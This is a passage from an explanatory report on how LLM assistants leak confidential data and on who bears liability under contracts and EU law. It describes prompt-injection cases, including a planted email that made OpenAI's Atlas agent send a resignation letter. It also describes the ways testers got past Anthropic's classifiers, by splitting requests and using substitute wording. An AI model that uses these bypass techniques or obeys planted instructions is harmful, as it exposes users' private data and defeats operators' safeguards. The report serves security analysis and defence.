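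Most of Nasr and colleagues' other tests concern prompt injection, and some of the planted instructions were to send out private data. The Protect AI filter made some of these attacks impossible because it misclassified the secret as an attack and removed it from the text, so Nasr and colleagues left those cases out of its score. In general, their success rates apply to confidential data only if the assistant can reach that data and send it somewhere, in which case a successful attack means the defence failed at the step that was supposed to protect the data.

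A model that resists requests for harmful content may protect secrets less well, because developers train models heavily to refuse a few well-known kinds of harmful request, while an operator's confidentiality rule may be a single sentence that the model has never seen before. Research on extracting training data provides some evidence for this. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues found that simple jailbreaks extracted the text of children's books from Gemini almost as well as their more elaborate attack did.

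The theorem by Wolf and colleagues needs more care when applied to secrets. For harmful content, the existence of a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a bomb is already a problem. For a secret, the existence of a prompt proves very little, because almost any chatbot will print Bruno's social security number if the prompt contains the number and asks the model to repeat it. The attacker has to find a prompt without already knowing the secret. If the number is in the context, such a prompt plausibly exists, because models learn from a great deal of text that repeats or summarises earlier passages. The badly behaved part of the mixture would then be the part that answers anyone who asks. If the number is in neither the context nor the weights, this part of the model can only guess, however strongly the prompt favours it.

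The same applies to Dutt and colleagues' point that training makes bad replies rare but never impossible, because a model that happens to guess a number it has never had access to has not leaked it.

Ball and colleagues' argument about prompt filters applies more easily to leaks of confidential information, because it does not depend on what the hidden request asks for. The request could be for a customer's PIN, provided that the model has the PIN.

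The argument about output filters applies only partly here. A bank can search every reply for the exact digits of a PIN, which is much easier than judging whether a business plan will cause harm. But a model under an attacker's control can write the PIN in another form, as the models in the SaTML contest did with a six-character secret. The filter would have to recognise every form the attacker might get the model to use, including a choice of words that means nothing to anyone else.

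## Continuous testing and third-party security providers

Developers cannot prove that their instructions, training and filters will prevent leaks, so they keep attacking their own products and fixing the weaknesses they find. Many operators also pay outside companies to test, filter or monitor their assistants. A test without failures gives only a statistical upper limit on how often leaks occur. An outside company that reads an assistant's messages can also leak them.

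### How OpenAI tests its Atlas browser

Companies that test continuously collect attacks from researchers, outside testers and their own logs, and use language models to generate new ones. When an attack works, they retrain the model or change the software around it, then test again. Some also pay outsiders who report failures that their own staff missed.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a cycle for Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. If the user has logged in to an email account, an instruction planted in a message could make ChatGPT forward confidential documents to a stranger.

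OpenAI trained a language model to find such attacks before outsiders do. The attacking model drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this feedback to revise the instruction several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to reuse strategies that worked. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from customers, so its own attacking model learns more from each attempt than an outsider can.

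In one example, the attacking model wrote an e-mail instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks that had succeeded against the old one, and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can add it to this process.

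OpenAI's automated attacker is a much better test than a fixed set of old attacks because it adapts to the product. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports. But people can find attacks that an automated attacker misses, as they did in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so a bank cannot tell how much safer the update made Atlas. The system card for Opus 5 is more useful here because it gives attackers' success rates on the first attempt and within 15 attempts.

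OpenAI evidently expects some attacks to succeed, because it also advises users on how to limit the damage. It recommends checking the agent's actions before confirming them, giving it narrow tasks, and keeping it logged out of accounts unless a task requires a login. Staying logged out is the most reliable of these measures, since an agent without access to a mailbox cannot forward its contents.

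### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for a different problem, stopping Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the guardrail filters it uses for this, which are also called Constitutional Classifiers. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and use it to generate training examples of both. One classifier reads the user's message, and another reads the reply as the model writes it. To cover a new threat, the developers can change the list and generate more examples.

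The first version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers also found two ways around it. They could split a forbidden request into pieces, scatter them through a harmless text and have the model reassemble them, or they could have the model answer in substitute words that made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

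Such tricks make the model less capable. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. This hinders an attacker who wants help with complicated chemistry, but it would probably protect a PIN much less, because writing out four digits in disguise takes little skill.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the question. This was harder to jailbreak but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce this, Anthropic added a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers Claude already computes while writing a reply. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier model, and software combines the two scores.

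Anthropic tested each version through a bounty programme, with support from HackerOne, which runs such programmes. Participants looked for one method that would get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows the results, with computing requirements relative to the first design.

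| Version | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk failure, after 30 hours of work, but no method that produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

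The fall in cost is large and convincing. Refusals fell less than the original paper's 0.38% suggests, because the first design refused only 0.073% in this comparison, probably after Anthropic had adjusted its threshold. The evidence for greater security is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the first design's failure rate, one would expect about 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also did not all guard the same Claude model, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

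Results also depend on who takes part. No participant in the bounty programme found a method that beat the third version on all eight questions, but experts outside it found such methods with considerable effort and automated tools.

A hospital cannot use these classifiers to protect its records. A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a patient's diagnosis is harmless in a reply to that patient and a leak in a reply to another patient, and the text of the conversation may not reveal who is asking. The scoring would also be too lenient for confidential data. A jailbreak that works on five of the eight weapons questions does not count as a high-risk failure, but a single correct answer is enough to disclose a PIN. A company could write a constitution about confidentiality and train a similar classifier,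 which might well help, but it would need to measure the new classifier's performance separately.

### What a test without failures can support

Suppose *n* independent attacks have all failed. If each had a true success rate of *p*, the chance of this result was (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left-hand side is close to e^(−*pn*), which gives

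*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 160 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/160, or about 1.9%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such 160-attack tests would have produced a success. A supplier would need about 300,000 attacks without a success to support a rate of one in 100,000, which would keep the total risk over a thousand attempts to 1%.

The bound covers only attacks like those in the test. For example, the 160 refused requests in the study by Fairoze and colleagues did not show what a decoder could recover from other replies.

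Test evidence also covers only one version of the product. When OpenAI retrains its browser agent, the earlier results concern a model that users no longer have. Those results are still some evidence about the new model, but training can make a model worse at a task nobody was monitoring, as when the smaller Apertus model leaked more after later training stages. Frequent repairs probably make the product safer, but they also make its safety harder to measure, because a developer that updates its model every month may never collect 300,000 results on the same version.

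A supplier can also mislead its customers, or itself, by repeating a test until it goes well. If the true success rate is 1%, a batch of 160 attacks has about a 20% chance of containing no successful attacks. A supplier that runs ten batches has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean result to show the bank. The bank should ask for the results of every batch, including those run before the latest repair.

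### Official statements on the remaining risk

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", quoted in Air Force Times' *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (2025).

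Microsoft told the same publication that its security team continuously attacks Copilot, blocks users who try to exploit flaws, and monitors the assistant for abnormal behaviour. It also said that it "ensures its generative AI systems remain resilient against evolving threats". This is not a guarantee against leaks, because a company can still call its system resilient after a leak if it repairs the fault quickly.

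David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He favours limits outside the model, such as reducing its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that opens a stranger's e-mail would then lose access to any tool the stranger isn't allowed to use.

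He also fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. Programmers first described that flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on SQL without protecting themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most of their software, and this time they may have no complete fix to adopt later.

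Hollister (2026), of the security company Darktrace, says research by NIST, the US standards institute, proves that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Darktrace sells an alternative to fixed rules, so it benefits from this claim. Like the theorems on filters, the claim can't apply to a guardrail that refuses everything, and a hospital can't use it to estimate how much effort an attack on its own product would take.

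### What outside providers do

Outside red teams attack a product and report what they find. For example, government institutes in the UK and the US and the research organisation FAR.AI tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Outsiders bring methods that the developer's staff may not have thought of. They can also work on a test copy that contains only invented patient records, so the hospital does not have to show them any real ones.

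Some companies provide guardrail filters that check the messages going into the model, the replies coming out, or both. Monitoring companies collect logs and look for signs of an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their prompts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. He suggests that operators may need to log everything the model reads and writes to spot such signs.

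A gateway is a single point through which an organisation's programs reach many models. It typically stores the API keys, the passwords that model providers use to identify and bill the customer. It may also record spending, apply filters and choose which company handles each request. Some organisations run their own gateway, and others use a commercial one.

Except for red teams, these providers usually need access to real conversations.

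### One message through a filter service

Suppose the rebuilt hospital portal uses an outside filter service and a commercial gateway, and Anna asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her current medicines.

1. The hospital's server loads Anna's record and sends her message to the filter service over an encrypted connection. The service decrypts the message, because its classifier cannot judge text that it cannot read.
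2. The classifier checks the message for signs of a jailbreak, and the service tells the server to allow it. The service may also store the message and the result.
3. The server sends the whole context, including Anna's diagnosis and medicines, to the gateway. The gateway decrypts it, chooses a company that hosts the model and forwards it.
4. The host decrypts the context and runs the model. The reply comes back through the gateway.
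5. The server sends the reply to the filter service, along with Anna's question. The service checks both, and the server displays the answer.

The company running the filter service can now see that Anna asked about ibuprofen and, if the answer mentions her other medicines, which ones she takes. The gateway and the host have received her full record. Encryption kept outsiders from reading the data in transit between the companies, but each company could read what it received.

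A filter usually needs more input to work better. Cunningham and colleagues improved their classifier by giving it the question along with the reply. A filter that checks for planted instructions also needs the retrieved documents. To judge whether a reply discloses another patient's data, a filter would need Anna's identity and a record of what she is allowed to see.

Bruno uses the portal too, and his messages pass through the same companies. If the gateway stores messages, its logs will contain both patients' records. The portal's access control doesn't protect those records from someone who steals the logs.

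The exposure can be greater with assistants that use tools. The security firm Security Arsenal describes a researcher who set up a fake model service on the internet. Directories of "free" AI services soon listed it, and it received a request from a real programming assistant. The request contained the conversation so far, a list of the developer's files, and descriptions of all the tools the assistant could use on the developer's computer. The researcher did not exploit this, but a criminal could have replied with an instruction to run one of the tools.

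### Evidence on filter products

Much of the published evidence on security products comes from companies that sell them. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, for instance, comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security software. In November 2024, the researchers entered known jailbreaks by hand into 17 chatbot products, which the paper does not name. Every product failed in some way, and jailbreaks spread over several messages produced malware, hate speech and other forbidden content in 40% to 55% of attempts.

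The same jailbreaks never produced personal data, but there may have been nothing to leak, because a public chatbot normally has no other customer's records in its context. When Otroshi Shahreza put other people's records in the context, several models disclosed them to users who had not tried a jailbreak. Unit 42's conclusion that current models have robust protections against data leaks is therefore too strong.

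The number of attempts also makes the result look stronger than it is. The researchers tried to extract personal data 850 times with multi-message jailbreaks, which would give a bound of about 0.35%. But they used only ten prompts, running each one five times on each of the 17 products, so they tested 170 different pairings of a prompt and a product. If repeating a prompt on the same product usually gives the same result, the bound is closer to 1.8%. Ten prompts are also a very small sample of what an attacker might write.

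Unit 42 recommends running several filters at their strictest settings, but its parent company sells such filters. Its test did not compare products with and without them, so it does not show how much they help. Independent evidence is less favorable to filters. Nasr and colleagues tested four with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adaptive attacks got past each of them in most cases.

At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Rebecca Lynch of Nvidia demonstrated attacks on several AI products and showed that their filters sometimes miss a few places where untrusted text can enter. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that her colleague Rich Harang advised designers to assume that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". A hospital that follows this advice can still use a filter to block careless attackers and raise an alarm,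 but it will not give the model access to a record just because a filter is in place.

### Bait credentials in two million prompts

From July to November 2026, HD Moore and his colleagues at the security firm Dragos tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that they put bait into about two million prompts and found three breaches of AI providers, stolen prompts, and providers that had ignored "zero data retention" settings, which customers expect to keep their prompts from being stored.

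According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a web link that existed nowhere else, a fake login, and a working key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The researchers sent each secret only once, to one provider, so if anyone later opened the link or used the key, the researchers would know which prompt it had come from and which companies had handled it.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that somebody stole a couple of hundred of the AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarizes a report by Ars Technica, says the thieves looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and created their own users to keep access. The providers had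 processed the bait alongside requests from real customers, so the thieves almost certainly copied those requests as well.

In some cases, the provider rejected the request before the model ran, and the thieves still got the key. Moore infers that they were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems. Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks could not have prevented this, because the model never read the prompt.

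The experiment also caught companies that had authorized access to the prompts but used them in ways the customer had not agreed to. The researchers sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which secrets turned up later. They concluded that some resellers had logged the prompts and passed them to people who tried the credentials. The marketplace's ordinary logging functions showed resellers the text, so they did not need to break into anything.

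A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two-thirds, so the marking apparently had no effect. A visit to a link proves that some system extracted it from the prompt and followed it, but not that a person read the text. In other cases, someone opened a link months after the only request that contained it, and one link appeared in a company's internal chat. Both are hard to explain unless someone had stored the prompts.

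Many of the test prompts went through OpenRouter, the commercial gateway that Zheng and colleagues had used to reach their 41 models. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter's own systems were not part of the breach. OpenRouter removed three hosts, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its services, and adopted Dragos's method for its own checks.

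The magazine adds that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the three hosts. But ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, citing OpenRouter's statement and a report by BleepingComputer, so the names may have become public later. Their explanations, as ENTER.CO relays them, describe three different faults:

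- Together AI said that an AI programming agent had exposed a password to one of its code stores. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a configuration error had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

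None of these faults involved a jailbreak. The disclosures also support Dragos's findings, which would otherwise rest largely on the word of a company that sells security products.

The experiment does not give a reliable leak rate. Two hundred stolen keys among two million prompts is one in 10,000, but a thief may have copied many more keys without using them. The thefts also seem to have affected a few hosts at particular times, so an average over all prompts would be a poor estimate of the risk at any one host. Because many of the prompts went through a gateway to smaller hosts, the results are weak evidence of the risk to an operator that buys directly from a large developer.

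### Another copy with every provider

Each company that reads or stores a hospital's messages is another place from which someone can steal them. If five companies hold the messages and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, assuming the breaches are independent. They may not be, because one attacker may target several providers of the same kind.

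Gateways attract thieves because they hold keys for many services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, in which intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' computers. In October and November 2026, attackers had AI agents search the internet for exposed gateways and steal their keys, then used those keys to pay for the models that ran the agents, according to an Amazon investigation reported in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon cautions that the agents may not have broken into every target on their lists. The thieves in the Dragos experiment used the same attack software, Artex, in November.

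Attackers can also target logs kept for monitoring. In 2025, researchers found a server belonging to the app maker Vyro AI that anyone could read without a password. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that it held 116 gigabytes of live logs, including users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in. An attacker with a stolen token might have been able to open that user's whole chat history.

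A provider can only leak what it has received. An intruder who broke into Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website, got the names and e-mail addresses of API customers. The stolen data contained no prompts or API keys, according to *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025). The hospital should therefore ask what each provider needs to see.

The risk of a breach at the filter company can determine whether a filter is worth buying. Suppose a jailbreak of a hospital's assistant would expose one patient's record, and an outside filter reduces the yearly chance of this from 10% to 5%. If the filter company has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes 10,000 conversations, the filter prevents an average of 0.05 exposed records a year but adds an average of 100 exposed conversations. The balance would shift toward the filter if the assistant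 served a ward and held hundreds of records in its context. It would also shift that way if the hospital ran the filter on its own servers, because no other company would receive the text.

Moore gives similar advice about the model. An operator that hosts it on its own machines doesn't have to show its prompts to anyone, but this is expensive. Otherwise, he recommends buying directly from a large provider, or at least choosing each host on a gateway by name. Cybernews quotes him as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". If a host passes on a prompt it received from the gateway, the hospital's privacy setting may not go with it.

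The hospital can also send less confidential information by using software that replaces Anna's name and patient number with a code before sending the context, then restores them when the reply arrives. Some gateways remove anything that looks like a password or an API key. This works well for keys, which have fixed formats, but such a filter will not recognise a planned merger or an unusual illness that identifies the patient.

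Operators can use Dragos's method themselves by putting fake credentials into some of their prompts and treating any use of them as a breach. If nobody uses the credentials, that is weak evidence of safety, because a thief may want other information. For example, someone could read Anna's diagnosis in a stolen log without leaving any trace that the hospital could see.

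## What contracts promise and what the law requires

The companies that handle a hospital's prompts usually promise in their contracts to keep the prompts confidential. These promises concern how a company treats the data on its own systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises business customers that a model will withhold data from a user who attacks it. EU law requires security appropriate to the risk, not an absolute guarantee, so after a leak the parties will mostly argue about which precautions each of them took.

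### The suppliers' terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require it to protect a customer's confidential information as it protects its own, and with "no less than reasonable care". OpenAI's services agreement commits it to "take reasonable measures" to protect such information, and to disclose it only to staff and contractors who need it. Both companies treat everything the customer sends to the model, and everything the model returns, as the customer's confidential information.

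The table compares the main terms. The OpenAI column uses the company's May 2025 agreement, which OpenAI replaced on 1 January 2026. The newer terms seem to differ little on these points. A version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, has nearly the same wording on confidentiality, security and the cap on damages. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives the same cap for the general version of 1 January 2026.

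| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer agrees | No |
| Warranty | The service matches its documentation, otherwise "as is" | "As is" |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits, after a breach of confidentiality | Recoverable up to the cap | Not recoverable |
| Cap on damages | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
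| Lawsuits the supplier pays for | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Lawsuits the customer pays for | Those about its content, its application or its misuse of the service | Those about its inputs or its misuse of the service |

OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but neither company lifts its cap for an ordinary breach of confidentiality. The last two rows describe indemnities, which are promises to pay if an outsider sues the other party. The supplier might have to pay if a model copied a novel into the hospital's newsletter and the publisher sued, but its indemnity would not cover a claim by Bruno if the model revealed his diagnosis.

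Google and Microsoft make similar commitments. Google Cloud says it does not train its own models on customers' data without permission, and its indemnity for generative AI covers claims such as copyright infringement. Microsoft's standard data protection terms promise appropriate technical and organisational measures, and its Customer Copyright Commitment concerns intellectual property.

OpenAI also commits to a separate list of security measures, including encrypting stored data, separating customers' data by account, requiring multi-factor login for its staff and commissioning penetration tests at least once a year. The list doesn't mention jailbreaks, prompts or the model's replies, but it does include a general commitment to follow industry best practices for preventing authorised users from accessing data they have no rights to. A hospital's lawyer might argue that this commitment covers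 a patient who jailbreaks the portal, but the examples listed after it concern OpenAI's employees and its own use of the data.

The terms are weakest for new products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, do not warrant that content in beta services will be "secure", and they make customers responsible for content that OpenAI's agents "share on your behalf". If an e-mail with a planted instruction made a hospital's agent send out a patient's file, OpenAI could cite the second of these terms. The hospital could reply that the agent had acted on the attacker's behalf, not the hospital's.

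Builders who publish a custom GPT accept even more risk. They grant its users an irrevocable licence to copy and distribute any of the builder's material that appears in its replies, and OpenAI counts the GPT's instructions as part of that material. If the instructions leak, the builder would therefore find it hard to stop users from sharing them.

### Security appropriate to the risk

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital is the controller of its patients' records. OpenAI (2025) describes itself as the customer's processor in a data processing addendum for contracts from 1 January 2026.

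Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the kind of data, and how likely and serious any harm would be. They must also regularly test whether the measures work. Red teaming can be part of that testing, and a statistical bound can help show that a measure was appropriate. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* uses almost the same wording for its security measures, which are designed to be "appropriate to the risk".

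The standard becomes stricter as better protection becomes available. A hospital could once have claimed it didn't know that models can disclose records even when instructed not to. That claim is much harder to make now that researchers have measured such failures and ordinary access control would prevent them at little cost.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 32 in a case where hackers had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. The court held that the leak did not in itself prove that the agency's security measures were inadequate, but that the agency had to prove they were appropriate. The agency could not escape liability merely because outsiders had carried out the attack. The court also accepted that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as damage, if the person proves that fear.

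### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It comes closer to the subject of jailbreaks than the GDPR does, because it requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to threats that include "confidentiality attacks". This is still a duty to take suitable precautions, so a successful attack would not automatically breach it.

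These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices. An assistant that only gives patients their appointment times would probably fall outside both groups. The provider of the complete system is responsible for meeting the duties. If a software company builds an emergency triage assistant on a general model and sells it under its own name, it must meet Article 15, even if the weakness is in the model it bought.

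### Personal data in the weights

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so it matters whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of two events is "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that a user would obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

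Regulators have to decide this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood extraction attacks. Access matters too, because a model that anyone can query faces more attackers than one that only a few employees can use.

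The Board gives no number for "insignificant". A developer might call the 0.17% extraction rate that Makhlouf and colleagues found for e-mail addresses occurring only once insignificant, but a regulator could reply that in a large dataset that rate would still affect many people.

If the model is not anonymous, anyone who stores or runs it may be handling the personal data in its weights. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines could therefore have duties towards people who have never been its patients. If the developer had collected Bruno's phone number from the web and the model revealed it, his main claim would be against the developer, which chose to train on it. Even if the model is anonymous, the law still covers the records the hospital puts in the context.

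### Who pays when the portal leaks

Suppose a hospital in the EU still runs the original portal, where the model reads several patients' records and only an instruction protects them. Anna jailbreaks the model and obtains Bruno's diagnosis.

The hospital must report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell Bruno if the risk to him is high, which it may well be if a diagnosis leaks. The supplier must inform the hospital "without undue delay" if it learns of a personal data breach, but OpenAI defines this as a breach of security affecting data that it or its contractors process. A jailbreak of the hospital's application may not count. The hospital will probably have to find the leak in its own logs.

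Bruno can claim compensation from the hospital for financial loss and for distress. The hospital then has to prove that its security was appropriate, which will be hard because it put Bruno's record in Anna's session when the task didn't require it. The authority can also fine the hospital up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 32. The maximum doubles if the authority finds a breach of the GDPR's basic principle of confidentiality.

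Suppose a different hospital runs an assistant for ward doctors that has to read the records of every patient on the ward. The hospital limited it to that ward's records and staff, tested it against adaptive attacks, fixed the flaws the tests found and kept logs. A doctor who may see only some of the records jailbreaks it and gets another patient's diagnosis. Like the first hospital, this one has leaked one record, but it can argue that the assistant couldn't do its job with less data and that the hospital took the precautions available. If the court agrees, the patient may get nothing from the hospital. If the authority still finds a breach, it has to take those precautions into account when it sets the fine.

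Bruno could also sue the supplier. As a processor, the supplier is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the hospital's lawful instructions. Bruno would have to argue that the supplier's own security fell short of Article 32, and the supplier would answer that the hospital decided what to put in the context. OpenAI, for example, makes customers responsible for certain configuration and design decisions. If a court holds both the hospital and the supplier responsible, Bruno can collect the whole sum from either, and the one that paid can recover the other's share. The liability caps in the supplier's terms do not bind Bruno, because he never signed them.

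The hospital will find it harder to recover money from the supplier. It might argue that the supplier broke the confidentiality clause, but the supplier sent the reply to the hospital's own server, and the hospital's software showed it to Anna. On that reading, the supplier only returned the hospital's data to the hospital, which would not breach even OpenAI's unqualified promise not to disclose data to third parties. Both contracts send disputes to arbitration, and an arbitrator might disagree. The clause applies much more clearly to other leaks, such as the one Dragos detected, in which prompts were stolen from a provider's servers.

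Even if its claim succeeded, the hospital could recover no more than it had paid the supplier over the previous 12 months. If it had paid €60,000 and the leak cost it €400,000 in legal fees, investigations, notices and compensation, it could recover at most €60,000.

If Bruno sues Anthropic, the hospital may even have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages, because the claim relates to data that the hospital supplied. The cap does not apply to this payment. The hospital would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violations of law or breach of the agreement. OpenAI requires a similar indemnity from customers for claims about their applications, and forbids them to let their users bypass its safeguards. OpenAI has removed the customer's indemnity from the US government edition of its terms, so a large enough buyer can evidently negotiate these terms.

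Some hospitals could be in breach of contract before any leak occurs. OpenAI forbids customers to send it health information covered by US privacy law unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. It also bases its standard data processing terms on the assumption that customers will not intentionally transfer sensitive data, so a hospital that deliberately puts diagnoses in the model's context needs different terms.

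### Why suppliers sign

A supplier can sign a confidentiality clause without being able to prevent every leak, just as a courier can promise delivery by noon without controlling the traffic. Each can expect to fail sometimes and set its prices accordingly. Most of the confidentiality clause is easier to keep than the courier's promise, because it requires reasonable care, which depends on the supplier's own conduct. A supplier that encrypts data, restricts its staff's access and fixes known faults may have kept its promise even if an attacker succeeds.

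The cap limits what the supplier pays when it is liable. Suppose the supplier has a 1% chance each year of having to compensate the hospital. With damages capped at €60,000, its expected cost is at most €600 a year, or 1% of the fees, whether the leak costs the hospital €400,000 or €40 million. Without a cap, the supplier would have to estimate the value of every customer's secrets, usually without being able to see them.

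The clause still gives the customer rights that no instruction to a model could provide. It forbids the supplier from selling the data or using it for its own purposes. Anthropic must destroy confidential information promptly on request, except for backups and anything it must keep by law. OpenAI accepts that money alone may not make up for a disclosure, so a customer can also ask a court for an order to stop one. The customer can end either contract if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days.

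A confidentiality clause can also affect whether information is legally protected as a trade secret. EU and US law protect a trade secret only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A manufacturer that enters a secret formula into an assistant may lose that protection, even if the formula never leaks, if the supplier has no duty to keep it confidential. With a suitable contract and restricted access, the manufacturer has a better chance of stopping a competitor from using a formula obtained through a jailbreak.

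The American Bar Association's model rules set a similar standard for lawyers, who must make reasonable efforts to prevent the disclosure of client information but do not break the rule if a leak happens despite those efforts. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) adds that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter the client's information into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs, and that a general consent clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A supplier's promise not to train on customer data can therefore determine whether a lawyer needs that consent, but it does nothing to stop a jailbreak.
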